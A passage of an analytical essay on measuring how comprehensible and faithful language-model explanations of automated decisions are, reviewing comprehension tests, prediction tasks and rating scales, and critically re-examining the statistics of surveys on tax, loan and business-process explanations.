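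The useful explanations were less clearly better than no explanation. Participants who got no explanation did not make significantly larger errors than those who got useful ones, although they earned significantly less in bonuses for accuracy. Satisfaction also isn't quite the same as feeling that one understands. Still, an agency that only asked readers whether they were happy with their letters couldn't have told the useful letters from the empty ones.

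### Questions with right answers

The largest trial to test comprehension comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used a Gemini model to simplify 31 texts, including legal documents and articles on personal finance. They recruited 4,563 people with no background in the subject they read about and used two five-option multiple-choice questions per text.

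Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, so readers of the simplified text still got more than half of the questions wrong. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. A taxpayer with money at stake would probably read more carefully than the survey participants, who had an incentive to finish quickly.

Readers of the simplified texts also rated their confidence 0.24 points higher and the task 0.33 points easier, on scales from −2 to 2. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. The averages alone don't establish this, because it is hard to compare 0.24 points of confidence with 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. But confidence also rose significantly in biology and literature, which aren't among the subjects where the paper reports better answers.

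In their pilot studies, participants given long texts searched for the answer instead of trying to understand, so the researchers shortened the texts. When participants could answer in their own words, many wrote too little to mark. The researchers also tested some participants without letting them look back at the text. Accuracy fell by up to about 9 points, but simplification helped by about as much. For an official letter, it seems fairer to let people keep the text, since a real taxpayer would have it.

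The order of the questions also matters. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), an experiment on explanations of recommendations, asked participants whether they accepted the recommendation before testing their comprehension, because the test questions might draw their attention to particular details. Participants rated their own understanding last. Results from Chromik and colleagues' supervised group suggest that people can rate their understanding differently after having to show it, so ratings from before and after a test aren't interchangeable.

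Hospitals have a similar problem with discharge letters. According to *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding*, a trade-press report, people who read an AI-written patient version fully reported 66.9% of the medication points they were meant to learn, compared with 50.8% for the standard letter. Readers of the AI version still failed to report nearly a quarter of all the points the letters were meant to teach.

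All these tests make people read the text, but someone who opens a real benefits letter may skim it anxiously and stop too early. *Moving beyond clear and simple to reach overwhelmed users* (Waterfield, 2026) describes how Social Security Scotland, the agency that pays many Scottish benefits, watched clients handle its decision letters. In the first five seconds, clients noticed a bright pink box with the words "Notice of determination" and not much else. With one draft, they flicked back and forth between pages to match up repeated payment figures, and some pages ended up on the floor. The final version gives the decision in a headline at the top, and everyone who tested it recognised their decision immediately.

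This is a designer's account of the agency's own work, with no control group and no stated number of participants, so we can't tell from it how much the new letter helps. No language model was involved either. None of the trials above tested a model-written explanation of an automated decision in an individual case, which is what the taxpayer would receive.

### When the right answer is "the letter doesn't say"

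A reader can understand every sentence and still draw conclusions that the letter doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a decision on raising a credit card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when asked for information that it didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, one kind of explanation was a curve showing how the prediction would change if a single fact changed, and people took features of the curve as evidence of that fact's importance.

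More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells the user what the current explanation can't show, then supplies one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

Clear explanations may even encourage the mistake. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated information well in the explanations they found easiest, but did badly on what those explanations left unspecified. A taxpayer who thinks the tax letter promises a refund may start spending the money, so a test of the letter should include a question such as "Will you receive a refund once you send the two statements?", with "The letter doesn't say" among the options.

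The test's author also has to decide whether to mark answers against the letter or against the case. For example, one question in the table is whether the authority has decided on the refund. Someone who reads the false letter about high income will answer that it refused, which is correct according to the letter but wrong according to the case. Marking against the letter measures only comprehensibility, so a clear but false letter can get full marks. If the author marks against the case, unfaithful letters lose marks too.

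### Predicting what the system would do

The answers in a prediction task always come from the decision logic, and a computer can generate the questions. Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, did this for a decision tree that classifies network traffic as harmless or threatening. For each decision, their program calculates the range each input value must stay within for the case to follow the same path through the tree, then asks about values inside or outside that range. They give a simpler example of a tree that identifies flowers. If a flower with petals 0.9 cm wide follows a path for widths between 0.8 and 1.75 cm, the program might ask whether the outcome would have been the same at 0.5 cm.

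Ten people answered such questions with "true", "false" or "unsure". They scored 17.3 out of 25 with explanations by GPT-4 and 12.4 with a template that described each step in the tree. Someone who picked true or false at random would average 12.5, so the template apparently taught the readers very little. All ten had a background in machine learning or security, so this early study doesn't show how lay readers would do. It also had no group without an explanation, so it's hard to know how much the readers could have guessed.

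Mayne and colleagues later added that comparison on a much larger scale, but with language models instead of people. They measured how far explanations help five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, predict a model's decisions. The five models made predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two facts. The result suggests that the explanations contain useful information, but the study did not test whether a loan applicant could extract it.

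A good prediction score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. In the experiment in which models explained their own behaviour better than other models did, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The replacements helped observers almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% of the possible improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from an account that any capable model could have written without access to how the original model reached its decision.

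### Why a wrong prediction is hard to interpret

A reader can fail a prediction task because the letter is unclear or because it is unfaithful, and the score alone doesn't show which. Most people who read the unclear tax letters have to guess, while the clear letters lead to mistakes on different questions. This table shows how a careful reader of each clear letter would do. The refund question is marked against the letter, and the predictions are marked against the validation rule.

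| Letter | Has the authority decided on the refund? | Sent back if income were half as high? | Sent back if only the March statement were added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and June missing | Right | Right | Right |
| March missing | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Income too high | Right | Wrong | Right |

The reader of the March letter expects the March statement to solve the problem and doesn't know about June. The reader of the income letter correctly predicts that adding March won't help, but only because they think their income is the obstacle. A test with only this prediction question would therefore pass one of the two bad letters. The test needs several questions, and its author should determine the correct answers by running every changed case through the decision program, not by intuition.

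To measure comprehensibility with a prediction task, a researcher should first have a program confirm that the letter is faithful and gives every ground for the decision. Wrong predictions then come from the wording or from the reader's difficulty in applying the letter. To measure faithfulness instead, the researcher could first ask readers questions about what the letter says and keep only those who pass. If those readers still predict wrongly, the letter's content is the likely cause. For a rule system, this way of measuring faithfulness is roundabout, because code can compare the letter with the rules directly. Prediction tasks are more useful there for testing whether people can apply a letter already known to be faithful.

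Either way, some participants should answer without seeing the letter, since many people could guess that a tax authority returns incomplete forms. The questions must also be answerable from a good letter. A taxpayer who has read that two statements are missing can't predict how a larger deduction would change the refund, so a wrong answer to that question isn't evidence against the letter.

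## How is a survey built to rate the two qualities?

A comprehension test measures understanding more directly than a rating does, but it needs new questions and an answer key for each kind of letter. A rating questionnaire needs only small changes from one kind of decision to the next, and it can also cover faithfulness.

Fahland and colleagues built such a questionnaire to find out whether richer prompts produce explanations that people consider better. They found no agreed way to measure an explanation's quality, so they collected the properties that earlier researchers had proposed and merged those that overlapped. They dropped properties that concern the user's experience more than the text. They removed interactivity because participants couldn't question the model, and satisfaction because the researchers didn't regard it as a property of an explanation.

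### Two scores from eighteen statements

Six dimensions remained, three for each score. In these definitions, the "condition" is whatever needs explaining, such as a late pizza or a returned tax file.

| Score | Dimension | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rated fidelity | Completeness | How far the explanation covers all the information relevant to the condition |
| Rated fidelity | Soundness | How truthful the explanation is about the condition |
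| Rated fidelity | Causability | Whether the explanation gives the reasons for the condition |
| Rated interpretability | Clarity | How unambiguous the explanation is |
| Rated interpretability | Compactness | How simple and compact the explanation's form is |
| Rated interpretability | Comprehensibility | Whether the explanation fits the rater's understanding of the problem and of how to react to it |

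Participants rate their agreement with three statements for each dimension, on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement about completeness reads "The explanation encompasses all aspects and outcomes related to the condition." For the tax survey, Limonad and colleagues changed the ending to "all aspects related to the status of your application", which puts the rater in the applicant's place.

The averages can hide a serious fault. Suppose a careful rater gives the letter that mentions only March a 7 for soundness, a 2 for completeness and a 6 for causability. Its rated fidelity is 5, the same as for a vague letter that gets a 5 on all three. The two letters need different fixes, so the agency should also look at the score for each dimension.

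Six more statements measure trust in the language model and curiosity about the condition, for a total of 24. Fahland and colleagues worried that volunteers' interest in the explanations might obscure the effect of the prompts, so they treated trust and curiosity as covariates, variables whose influence they could remove statistically. They think of both as attitudes that people bring to the survey, but participants rated these statements with the others after reading each explanation. A bad explanation could therefore lower a participant's trust, and removing the influence of trust would then also remove part of the difference between good and bad explanations.

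### Sorting the statements

Before the survey, Fahland and colleagues used card sorting to check whether each statement expressed its intended dimension. They wrote five statements for each of the eight dimensions, including trust and curiosity, and recruited 15 judges, five for each of three rounds. Every judge placed each of the 40 statements under the dimension that seemed to fit best. The hit ratio is the share of placements that match the intended dimension. A judge who sorted at random would score about 0.13.

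After each round, the researchers reworded statements that most judges had misplaced. At the end, they kept the best three of every five statements. This table shows the hit ratios and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency from the survey.

| Dimension | Hit ratio, first round | Hit ratio, final statements | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Soundness | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
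| Causability | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Compactness | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Curiosity | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Trust | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The final hit ratios are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best statements using the same placements that produced the ratios. For compactness, the ratio after three rounds was 0.69 for all five statements and 0.82 for the three they kept. A new group of judges would probably have done slightly worse.

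The comprehensibility dimension still did badly. Judges placed one of its statements under clarity 40% of the time, and under compactness and comprehensibility 30% each. Fahland and colleagues kept the statement because its wording matched their definition perfectly. That seems a weak reason, since the definition may be at fault if people place a matching statement elsewhere.

One soundness statement was placed under trust a third of the time. The two qualities are easy to confuse because one trust statement reads, "I feel secure in relying on the LLM tool for correct explanations." Someone who notices an error will probably rate both soundness and trust lower.

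Judges were better at separating the two scores. Across the 18 quality statements, they chose a dimension from the other score only about one time in eight. But sorting statements is easier than rating an explanation, so raters may still confuse faithfulness with comprehensibility.

### How consistent the answers were

Cronbach's alpha measures how far people's answers to a group of statements rise and fall together. For *k* statements, it is

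*k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total)

Variance measures how much answers differ between people. Suppose a dimension has three statements, each with a variance of 2. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to all three statements, the total has a variance of 18 and alpha is 1. If the total has a variance of 9, alpha is 0.5, close to the 0.49 for compactness.

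Fahland and colleagues consider alpha values between 0.6 and 0.8 acceptable. Alpha was 0.81 for rated fidelity and 0.80 for rated interpretability. Compactness was the only dimension below 0.6, and dropping its weakest statement raised its alpha only to 0.516. The researchers kept the statement because removing it did not significantly change the survey's results.

Of the six quality dimensions, compactness was the one judges recognised best, but it received the least consistent ratings. One possible reason is that its definition combines "simple" with "compact". The unclear but faithful tax letter, with its "periods 03 and 06", is very compact but hardly simple, so a rater might reasonably agree with one compactness statement about it and disagree with another. A third of the interpretability rating therefore comes from a very noisy dimension.

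The two overall figures are less reassuring than they look, partly because alpha rises with the number of statements. If the answers to every pair of statements have a correlation of 0.25, alpha is 0.5 with three statements and 0.75 with nine.

High consistency may also be undesirable here. Fahland and colleagues treat the three dimensions as components of a score, and components don't have to agree. The March letter is sound but incomplete, so a careful rater should answer the statements about soundness and completeness differently. A high alpha for rated fidelity could mean that the explanations were either good in every respect or bad in every respect. It could also mean that raters didn't notice the difference between soundness and completeness, like many of the readers in the music study by Kulesza and colleagues.

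### Understanding an explanation or agreeing with it

The comprehensibility dimension has an odd definition because the researchers merged several properties from a published list into it, including fit with the reader's existing beliefs, adjustment to the reader's background, and usefulness as a guide to action. Yet Fahland and colleagues excluded usefulness elsewhere because they considered it not intrinsic to an explanation.

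Fit with the reader's beliefs is closer to plausibility than to comprehensibility. In the earlier credit example, applicants' lack of savings counted in their favour. If raters follow the definition, they will rate a letter that truthfully reports this as less comprehensible than one that falsely blames the refusal on the lack of savings, even if both are equally easy to follow.

Knowing how to react is closer to usefulness, and the tax survey rated explanations on it even though the prompt told the models not to mention any required actions. An explanation could therefore lose marks for following the prompt. All four models had the same instruction, which probably limits the effect on comparisons between them. The problem matters more for anyone who reads the average as a measure of how well taxpayers would understand their letters.

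Both elements are worth measuring, but each needs its own statement. A survey could ask separately whether raters understood the explanation, whether they expected the reasons it gave, and whether they know what to do next. Then a low rating for a surprising but true explanation would no longer suggest that the writing was unclear.

### Two older scales

Researchers often use one of two older scales instead. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale's statements cover understanding, detail, completeness and usefulness, among other things.

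Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many were confused by the statement about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, so Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, and it came closest to measuring compactness. Without it, no statement on the scale directly lowers an explanation's score for padding.

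The remaining eight statements had an alpha of 0.86. Eight volunteers used them to rate good and bad explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but a sample of eight people is weak evidence for that. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly irrelevant as well as partly incorrect, so the ratings can't show whether the volunteers noticed the errors.

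The later version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven statements, rated from 1 to 5. The paper warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of explanations for people who don't write code, still used eight statements.

A single satisfaction score can also hide how complex a text is. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations that describe a change that would alter the outcome. Their satisfaction depended mostly on whether the change seemed feasible and the explanation trustworthy and complete, and was relatively independent of complexity. An agency that wants short, simple letters therefore has good reason to rate compactness separately, preferably with more consistent statements than Fahland and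 colleagues used.

The other scale is the System Causability Scale. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapted it from a popular questionnaire about the usability of software. It has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. For example, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

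Some of the ten statements suit a letter, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations", but others don't. A taxpayer can't change a letter's level of detail on demand, and whether the explanation arrived promptly has little to do with its content. Researchers have nevertheless used the scale for text written by a language model. In *APOLLO* (2024), participants used it to rate warnings about phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or other private information.

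Scores on the causability scale are easy to misread because they start at 0.2, not 0. Even ten ratings of "strongly disagree" add up to 10 out of a possible 50. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response, a number that appears to come from the usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is about average. But that questionnaire starts at 0, so the same level of agreement would give about 0.74 on the causability scale.

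Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", so it isn't obvious that anyone should add the ratings up. The same objection applies to Fahland and colleagues' averages.

In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated a scale into Italian and dropped one of the statements most relevant to lay readers, that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. They dropped it because only about half of the 15 experts they asked considered it necessary. They say the translated scale still needs tests of its reliability over time.

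The word "causability" means different things on the two questionnaires that use it. Holzinger and colleagues use it for how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding, which depends on the reader. Fahland and colleagues use it for whether the explanation gives the real reasons, so they count it towards fidelity. A confusing letter that lists the right reasons could score high on Fahland and colleagues' causability dimension and low on Holzinger and colleagues' scale.

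Neither older scale has a statement about whether the explanation is true. The satisfaction scale mentions accuracy, but only the software's. The causability scale includes a statement about inconsistencies between explanations, but a false explanation can still be consistent. Fahland and colleagues' soundness dimension does cover truth, but it requires raters to have some way of knowing what is true.

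### Showing raters the right answer

Participants in the process survey read a description of the process, a question about it, a reference explanation written by the researchers, and then GPT-4's explanation. The researchers instructed them to rate GPT-4's explanation against the reference, which the survey called the "ground truth". Limonad and colleagues used the same design for the tax cases.

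Fahland and colleagues used a reference to give all ratings a common baseline and to stop participants from relying on an incorrect explanation. The reference was also meant to keep differences in actual quality from distorting the results, since they were trying to measure perceived quality. For the same reason, they checked GPT-4's explanations against the reference themselves.

The reference makes faithfulness much easier to rate, because someone who has just read that the March and June statements are missing will see that the March letter leaves out June.

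But the rater is now comparing the model's explanation with the researchers' version, which an affected person can never do. A taxpayer who had a correct and readable account of the decision wouldn't need the model's letter. A high fidelity rating therefore means that the explanation resembles the researchers' version to someone who can see both, not that a taxpayer would notice if their letter were unfaithful.

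Showing raters the reference has a more troubling effect on rated interpretability. A rater who has read the reference can work out that "periods 03 and 06" in the unclear tax letter are March and June, and may well rate the letter as fairly clear. The reference also becomes part of the "understanding of the problem" that the comprehensibility dimension mentions, so an explanation that contradicts it could lose marks on that dimension for being wrong, even if every sentence is easy to follow.

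The ratings also depend on the reference being right. If it omits a genuine reason, a model that includes the reason may appear to have made it up. The risk is small for the missing income statements, because the researchers invented the case. It was probably larger for the loan example in the process survey, which used real data from a lender, so the researchers had to work out for themselves why loan offers were late. Holzinger and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where the truth behind a diagnosis isn't always well defined.

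The researchers checked GPT-4's text themselves. If the check worked, no explanation in the process survey seriously contradicted the reference. Differences in rated fidelity would then come mostly from what the explanations left out or how convincing they sounded, and the survey would provide little evidence about whether people notice false statements.

Fahland and colleagues acknowledge that they could have measured correctness separately, using a panel of experts, a language model as judge, extra survey questions about correctness, or precision and recall. Precision would be the share of an explanation's claims that are correct, and recall would be the share of the relevant facts that it includes. For a coded rule system, the program that made the decision can supply those facts.

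A simpler change would solve much of the problem for comprehensibility. Participants could rate the model's explanation for clarity, compactness and comprehensibility before they see the reference, then read the reference and rate the other three dimensions. The first ratings would then come from people who know roughly what the taxpayer knows.

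## What did people's ratings show?

Researchers have used the eighteen quality statements in two surveys. Fahland and colleagues ran one on business processes, using the same language model and varying the information in its prompt. The other, by Limonad and colleagues, was on tax refunds and used the same prompt template with different language models.

Both surveys are old by the standards of this field. The first received ethics approval in 2023 and used explanations written by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. The second survey's data appeared online in January 2025, and the newest of its four models dates from late 2024. We can't tell from either survey how highly people would rate a current model's explanations. The results of the comparison between prompts are more likely to hold for newer models, since a model given more information still has to fit it into a text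 someone can follow.

### Late pizzas, slow fines and late loan offers

Fifty people opened the business-process survey and 49 agreed to take part. The researchers recruited graduate students in computer science at Eindhoven University of Technology, employees of IBM Research and members of a Reddit forum for surveys. Nearly half of the participants were over 45. The survey was intended for people in information technology who might use a language model to explain processes in their own work, so the researchers didn't seek out loan applicants who had waited months for a loan.

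The researchers excluded two people whose answers hardly varied, leaving two random groups of 24 and 23. They report that the exclusion did not change which results were significant.

Everyone rated three explanations, one for each of three processes. GPT-4 had written two versions of each explanation, one from fewer inputs and one from more, and each group saw only one version. The inputs were the views described earlier: the order of the steps (process), the scores for each detail of a case (feature importance) and the estimated causal links.

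This table shows the average ratings on the 1-to-7 scale, before any statistical adjustment. In each pair, the first number is for the smaller set of inputs and the second is for the larger set.

| Question | Smaller set of inputs | Added input | Rated fidelity | Rated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why are pizzas delivered late? | Feature importance | Process | 3.86 → 4.44 | 4.16 → 3.98 |
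| Why do parking fines take so long? | Process and feature importance | Causal links | 3.23 → 3.71 | 3.63 → 2.56 |
| Why are loan offers late? | Process | Causal links | 3.62 → 4.05 | 3.25 → 3.31 |

Nine of the twelve averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people weren't very impressed with GPT-4's explanations when they could compare them with the researchers' own.

Fahland and colleagues concluded that the added input raises rated fidelity and lowers rated interpretability, though they had expected it to raise both. They based this conclusion on the direction of the changes in all three processes, "regardless of the significance of the effects", and they warn designers that raising one score may lower the other. They judged that the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss in interpretability for pizzas and loans, and that the reverse was true for parking fines.

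If this held generally, it would matter to anyone who writes prompts, because an agency that gave its model more of the decision logic would get letters that people found more faithful but harder to understand. But the table contains one exception. For loans, the average interpretability rating rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.31, and it falls only when the researchers adjust for trust and curiosity.

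The survey also couldn't test the paper's first hypotheses, which compare a model that has knowledge of the process with an "uninformed" one. All six prompts gave GPT-4 some knowledge of the process, so the survey only compares more information with less.

### Where the gains came from

The ratings for each dimension differ between the processes. With the causal links, the parking explanation gained 0.86 points for completeness, 0.44 for soundness and only 0.16 for causability, which is supposed to measure whether an explanation gives the reasons. Information about causes seems to have mainly made the explanation look fuller to these raters, which is strange.

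The loan explanation showed the opposite pattern. Its completeness rating barely changed (3.63 to 3.66), while soundness rose by 0.72 points and causability by 0.51. This fits the idea that causal links help a model give the right reasons much better. With about two dozen people in each group and eighteen such comparisons in the survey, some of these differences are probably noise.

People rated the pizza explanation 0.75 points higher for completeness when GPT-4 was also given the order of the steps. Its scores for the other two fidelity dimensions, soundness and causability, are uncertain because of what looks like a copying error. The paper prints the same two figures for pizzas as for loans, and they average to the right total only for loans.

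The longer list of inputs lowered the pizza explanation's ratings for clarity and compactness but raised its comprehensibility rating by 0.37 points. The parking explanation's ratings fell on all three dimensions of interpretability, with the largest drop in clarity, from 4.25 to 2.73.

### What the reported tests measured

Fahland and colleagues first tested the differences without any adjustment. Such a test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added input had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. None of the fidelity gains was significant (0.12 for pizzas, 0.11 for parking and 0.16 for loans). For interpretability, the parking result was significant (below 0.001), but the other two were not (0.51 and 0.81).

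They then repeated the analysis with trust and curiosity as covariates and reported that the input had a significant effect on both scores in all three processes. The paper's claims of significance are based on this second analysis, but the reported tests don't isolate the effect of the input.

The second analysis predicts each person's rating from three things:

rating = *a* + *b* × input + *c* × trust + *d* × curiosity + error

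The input is coded 0 for the smaller set and 1 for the larger, so *b* is the effect of the added input with trust and curiosity held constant. Finding out whether the input matters requires testing whether *b* differs from zero.

The paper reports the statistic *F*, which compares the variation in ratings that the predictors explain with the variation they leave unexplained. The first number in brackets after an *F* is the number of effects tested at once. A test of *b* alone would be written *F*(1, …), but the published results are all *F*(3,44), so they test *b*, *c* and *d* together. They show that at least one of input, trust and curiosity is related to the ratings, and a relationship with trust alone would be enough to produce these results.

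After adjustment, the two average interpretability ratings for loans were 3.31 and 3.27 on a seven-point scale, and a survey of 47 people could not detect a difference of 0.04 points. The paper nevertheless describes a substantial effect of the added input, citing *F*(3,44) = 10.56, *p* < 0.001. That result is significant because people who trusted the language model more also gave higher ratings.

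The reported effect sizes have the same fault. For loans, the paper gives an effect size of 0.572 for fidelity, but this is the share of the variation in ratings explained by all three predictors together, not by the added input alone. The input explained about 4% before the covariates were included.

The paper also claims that the fidelity gain may disappear when a reader has little trust in the model. The equation can't test this because its three effects don't include an input × trust term, which would let the effect of the input depend on trust.

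### Testing the input on its own

The published averages make it possible to estimate the missing test. The paper gives a standard error for each adjusted average, which is roughly how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the survey with different people. Dividing the difference between two averages by its own standard error shows whether the difference stands out from this variation:

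difference ÷ √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

For the interpretability of the parking explanation, the ratio is 1.28 ÷ √(0.17² + 0.18²), or about 5.2. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. The ratios in this table are approximations calculated from the published figures, not results from the paper. An exact test would need the individual responses, because the adjustment for trust and curiosity can make the two averages slightly dependent on each other.

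| Explanation | Score | Smaller set of inputs | Larger set of inputs | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzas | Rated fidelity | 3.84 | 4.46 | +0.62 | 2.0 |
| Parking fines | Rated fidelity | 3.31 | 3.62 | +0.31 | 1.1 |
| Loans | Rated fidelity | 3.65 | 4.02 | +0.37 | 1.9 |
| Pizzas | Rated interpretability | 4.13 | 4.01 | −0.12 | 0.5 |
| Parking fines | Rated interpretability | 3.73 | 2.45 | −1.28 | 5.2 |
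| Loans | Rated interpretability | 3.31 | 3.27 | −0.04 | 0.2 |

Only the drop in interpretability for parking fines is clearly larger than expected by chance. The fidelity gains for pizzas and loans are borderline, and the fidelity gain for parking fines could easily be due to chance.

The three fidelity gains are more convincing together than separately, because chance is less likely to produce three gains than one. Generous raters in one group can't easily explain them either, because the group that saw the fuller versions for pizzas and loans saw the thinner version for parking fines, according to the paper's table of conditions. A rough calculation combining the three unadjusted tests gives a ratio of about 2.7. So there is moderate evidence that these fuller prompts led to explanations that people rated as more faithful.

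The evidence for a loss of interpretability comes almost entirely from one explanation. The survey was too small to rule out moderate effects in the other two cases. For pizzas, the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of almost 0.4. For loans, it is about half a point in either direction.

Adjusting for trust may also distort these numbers a little, because the explanation can affect trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people trusted an AI system more when a language model had added written explanations to its charts. Any distortion matters little here, because the adjusted and unadjusted figures lead to the same conclusion.

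### Which group saw the causal links?

The paper is also inconsistent about which parking group read which explanation. In its table of conditions, group 1 read the explanation written without causal links and group 2 read the one written with them, but the description of the experiment reverses the groups. This problem with the parking result is more serious than the previous one because the whole trade-off depends on this case.

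The hypotheses don't number the groups, so they don't show which one received the causal links. The conclusion is that the links made the explanation seem more faithful and harder to understand. That fits only the table, in which group 2 received the links, because group 2 gave the higher ratings for fidelity and the lower ones for interpretability.

If the other description is correct, the causal links lowered rated fidelity by 0.31 points and raised rated interpretability by 1.28. The largest effect in the survey would then contradict the trade-off, and the three fidelity changes would no longer all be in the same direction.

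The table is probably right. The researchers had the data when they drew their conclusion, and a slip in one sentence is easier to make than a mistake in the whole analysis. A model would also plausibly write a less readable text when combining three views instead of two, particularly if they seem to contradict each other, as they did in the parking demonstration. Still, the researchers didn't correct the error in revision. The manuscript of January 2025 contains both descriptions, and the journal *Data & Knowledge Engineering* published the paper the next month, with "as perceived by users" added to its title. Both questionnaires are online, so anyone who relies on the trade-off should compare the two parking texts first.

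### Four models explain three tax decisions

The tax survey was larger, with 128 people. Limonad and colleagues wanted to know whether people's ratings could help a public agency choose a language model. They recruited participants through an EU research project on AI in government, starting with the project's partners and then their contacts.

The paper describes its sample as representative of taxpayers because 97.7% of participants said they paid tax, which is a weak argument. About three-quarters had a graduate degree, and 93% rated their own digital skills at 5 or more out of 7. Many people who struggle with a tax letter have neither advantage and might rate the same explanations very differently.

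Four models each explained the three cases described earlier: the missing statements, the $100 shortfall and the stalled application. Each participant rated two of the 12 explanations, written by different models, for a total of 256 ratings.

OpenAI made GPT-4o and Meta made Llama 3.1. IBM, where three of the researchers work, made Granite, the smallest of the three models whose size is known. Flan-UL2 was an older Google model from early 2023 with a different internal design. The averages in this table are adjusted for trust, curiosity, digital literacy and expertise in business processes.

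| Model | Ratings | Rated fidelity | Adjusted | Rated interpretability | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.44 | 4.35 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 4.93 | 4.85 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
| Granite 3 8B | 52 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.54 | 4.55 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 76 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.30 |

The researchers report significant differences between the models on both scores, but their analysis repeats the first survey's mistake of testing the models and covariates together. The results are *F*(7,248) = 48.41 for fidelity and 36.87 for interpretability. Comparing four models uses three of the seven numerator degrees of freedom, and the four covariates use the other four.

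This time, a proper test supports the conclusion about fidelity. An approximate calculation, which isn't in the paper and uses averages unadjusted for the covariates, gives *F*(3,252) = 9.8 for fidelity, above the threshold of about 2.6 for significance. The same calculation gives 1.3 for interpretability, so the survey provides no good evidence that people found any of these models easier to understand than the others.

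Limonad and colleagues also compared the best and worst models directly, and these comparisons do isolate the effect of the model. Llama beat Flan on fidelity (p < 0.001). Granite beat Flan on interpretability (p < 0.1), which the researchers call mildly significant, although it misses the usual standard. This second result is also weaker than it looks, because four models form six pairs, and if we pick the pair with the largest gap after seeing the results, that gap is likely to be fairly large by chance.

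An agency could therefore use the survey to reject Flan, but not to rank the other three models on fidelity or interpretability. The researchers also found the differences in fidelity among those three negligible. Granite's narrow lead on interpretability isn't a good reason to choose it, though an agency might reasonably prefer it because a small model is cheaper and easier to run on its own computers.

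The models may have differed in accuracy despite their similar ratings, since the tax survey had no count of errors comparable to the one in Van den Bulck and colleagues' check of credit and employment letters. That check, described earlier, found large differences in accuracy between models.

### The model with the shortest explanations

Flan was the only model that scored lower on fidelity than on interpretability. Limonad and colleagues think this is because its explanations were much more compact than the others in all three cases.

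Flan's short explanations left things out, which lowered its fidelity ratings by between 0.6 and 0.8 adjusted points compared with the other models. Flan also had the lowest average for interpretability. If the trade-off from the first survey had held here, people would have rated the short explanations as less faithful but easier to understand.

The reversal happened because Flan's fidelity score fell much further than its interpretability score. There is also little reason to compare the two scores, because they come from different statements, so a 4.2 for interpretability isn't necessarily better than a 4.0 for fidelity.

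If there were a general trade-off, models with higher fidelity should have lower interpretability. Llama, GPT-4o and Granite fall in that order, but the differences between them are too small to mean much, and Flan doesn't fit the pattern at all. The ratings show that people can rate a language model's explanations lower on fidelity without finding them any clearer. They don't directly test the first survey's claim, because changing the model is different from changing the prompt.

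### How much can twelve texts tell us?

The business-process survey used only one explanation per prompt, so its parking result is based on just two texts. Causal links may make GPT-4's explanations harder to follow. But a language model's output varies between runs, so GPT-4 may also have happened to write one clumsy draft, and a second attempt with the same prompt might have scored a point higher.

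The statistical tests can't distinguish between these possibilities because they only account for differences between readers. If another thousand people rated the same two parking texts, we would be more certain that one was harder to understand than the other, but we wouldn't learn any more about how causal links affect explanations in general.

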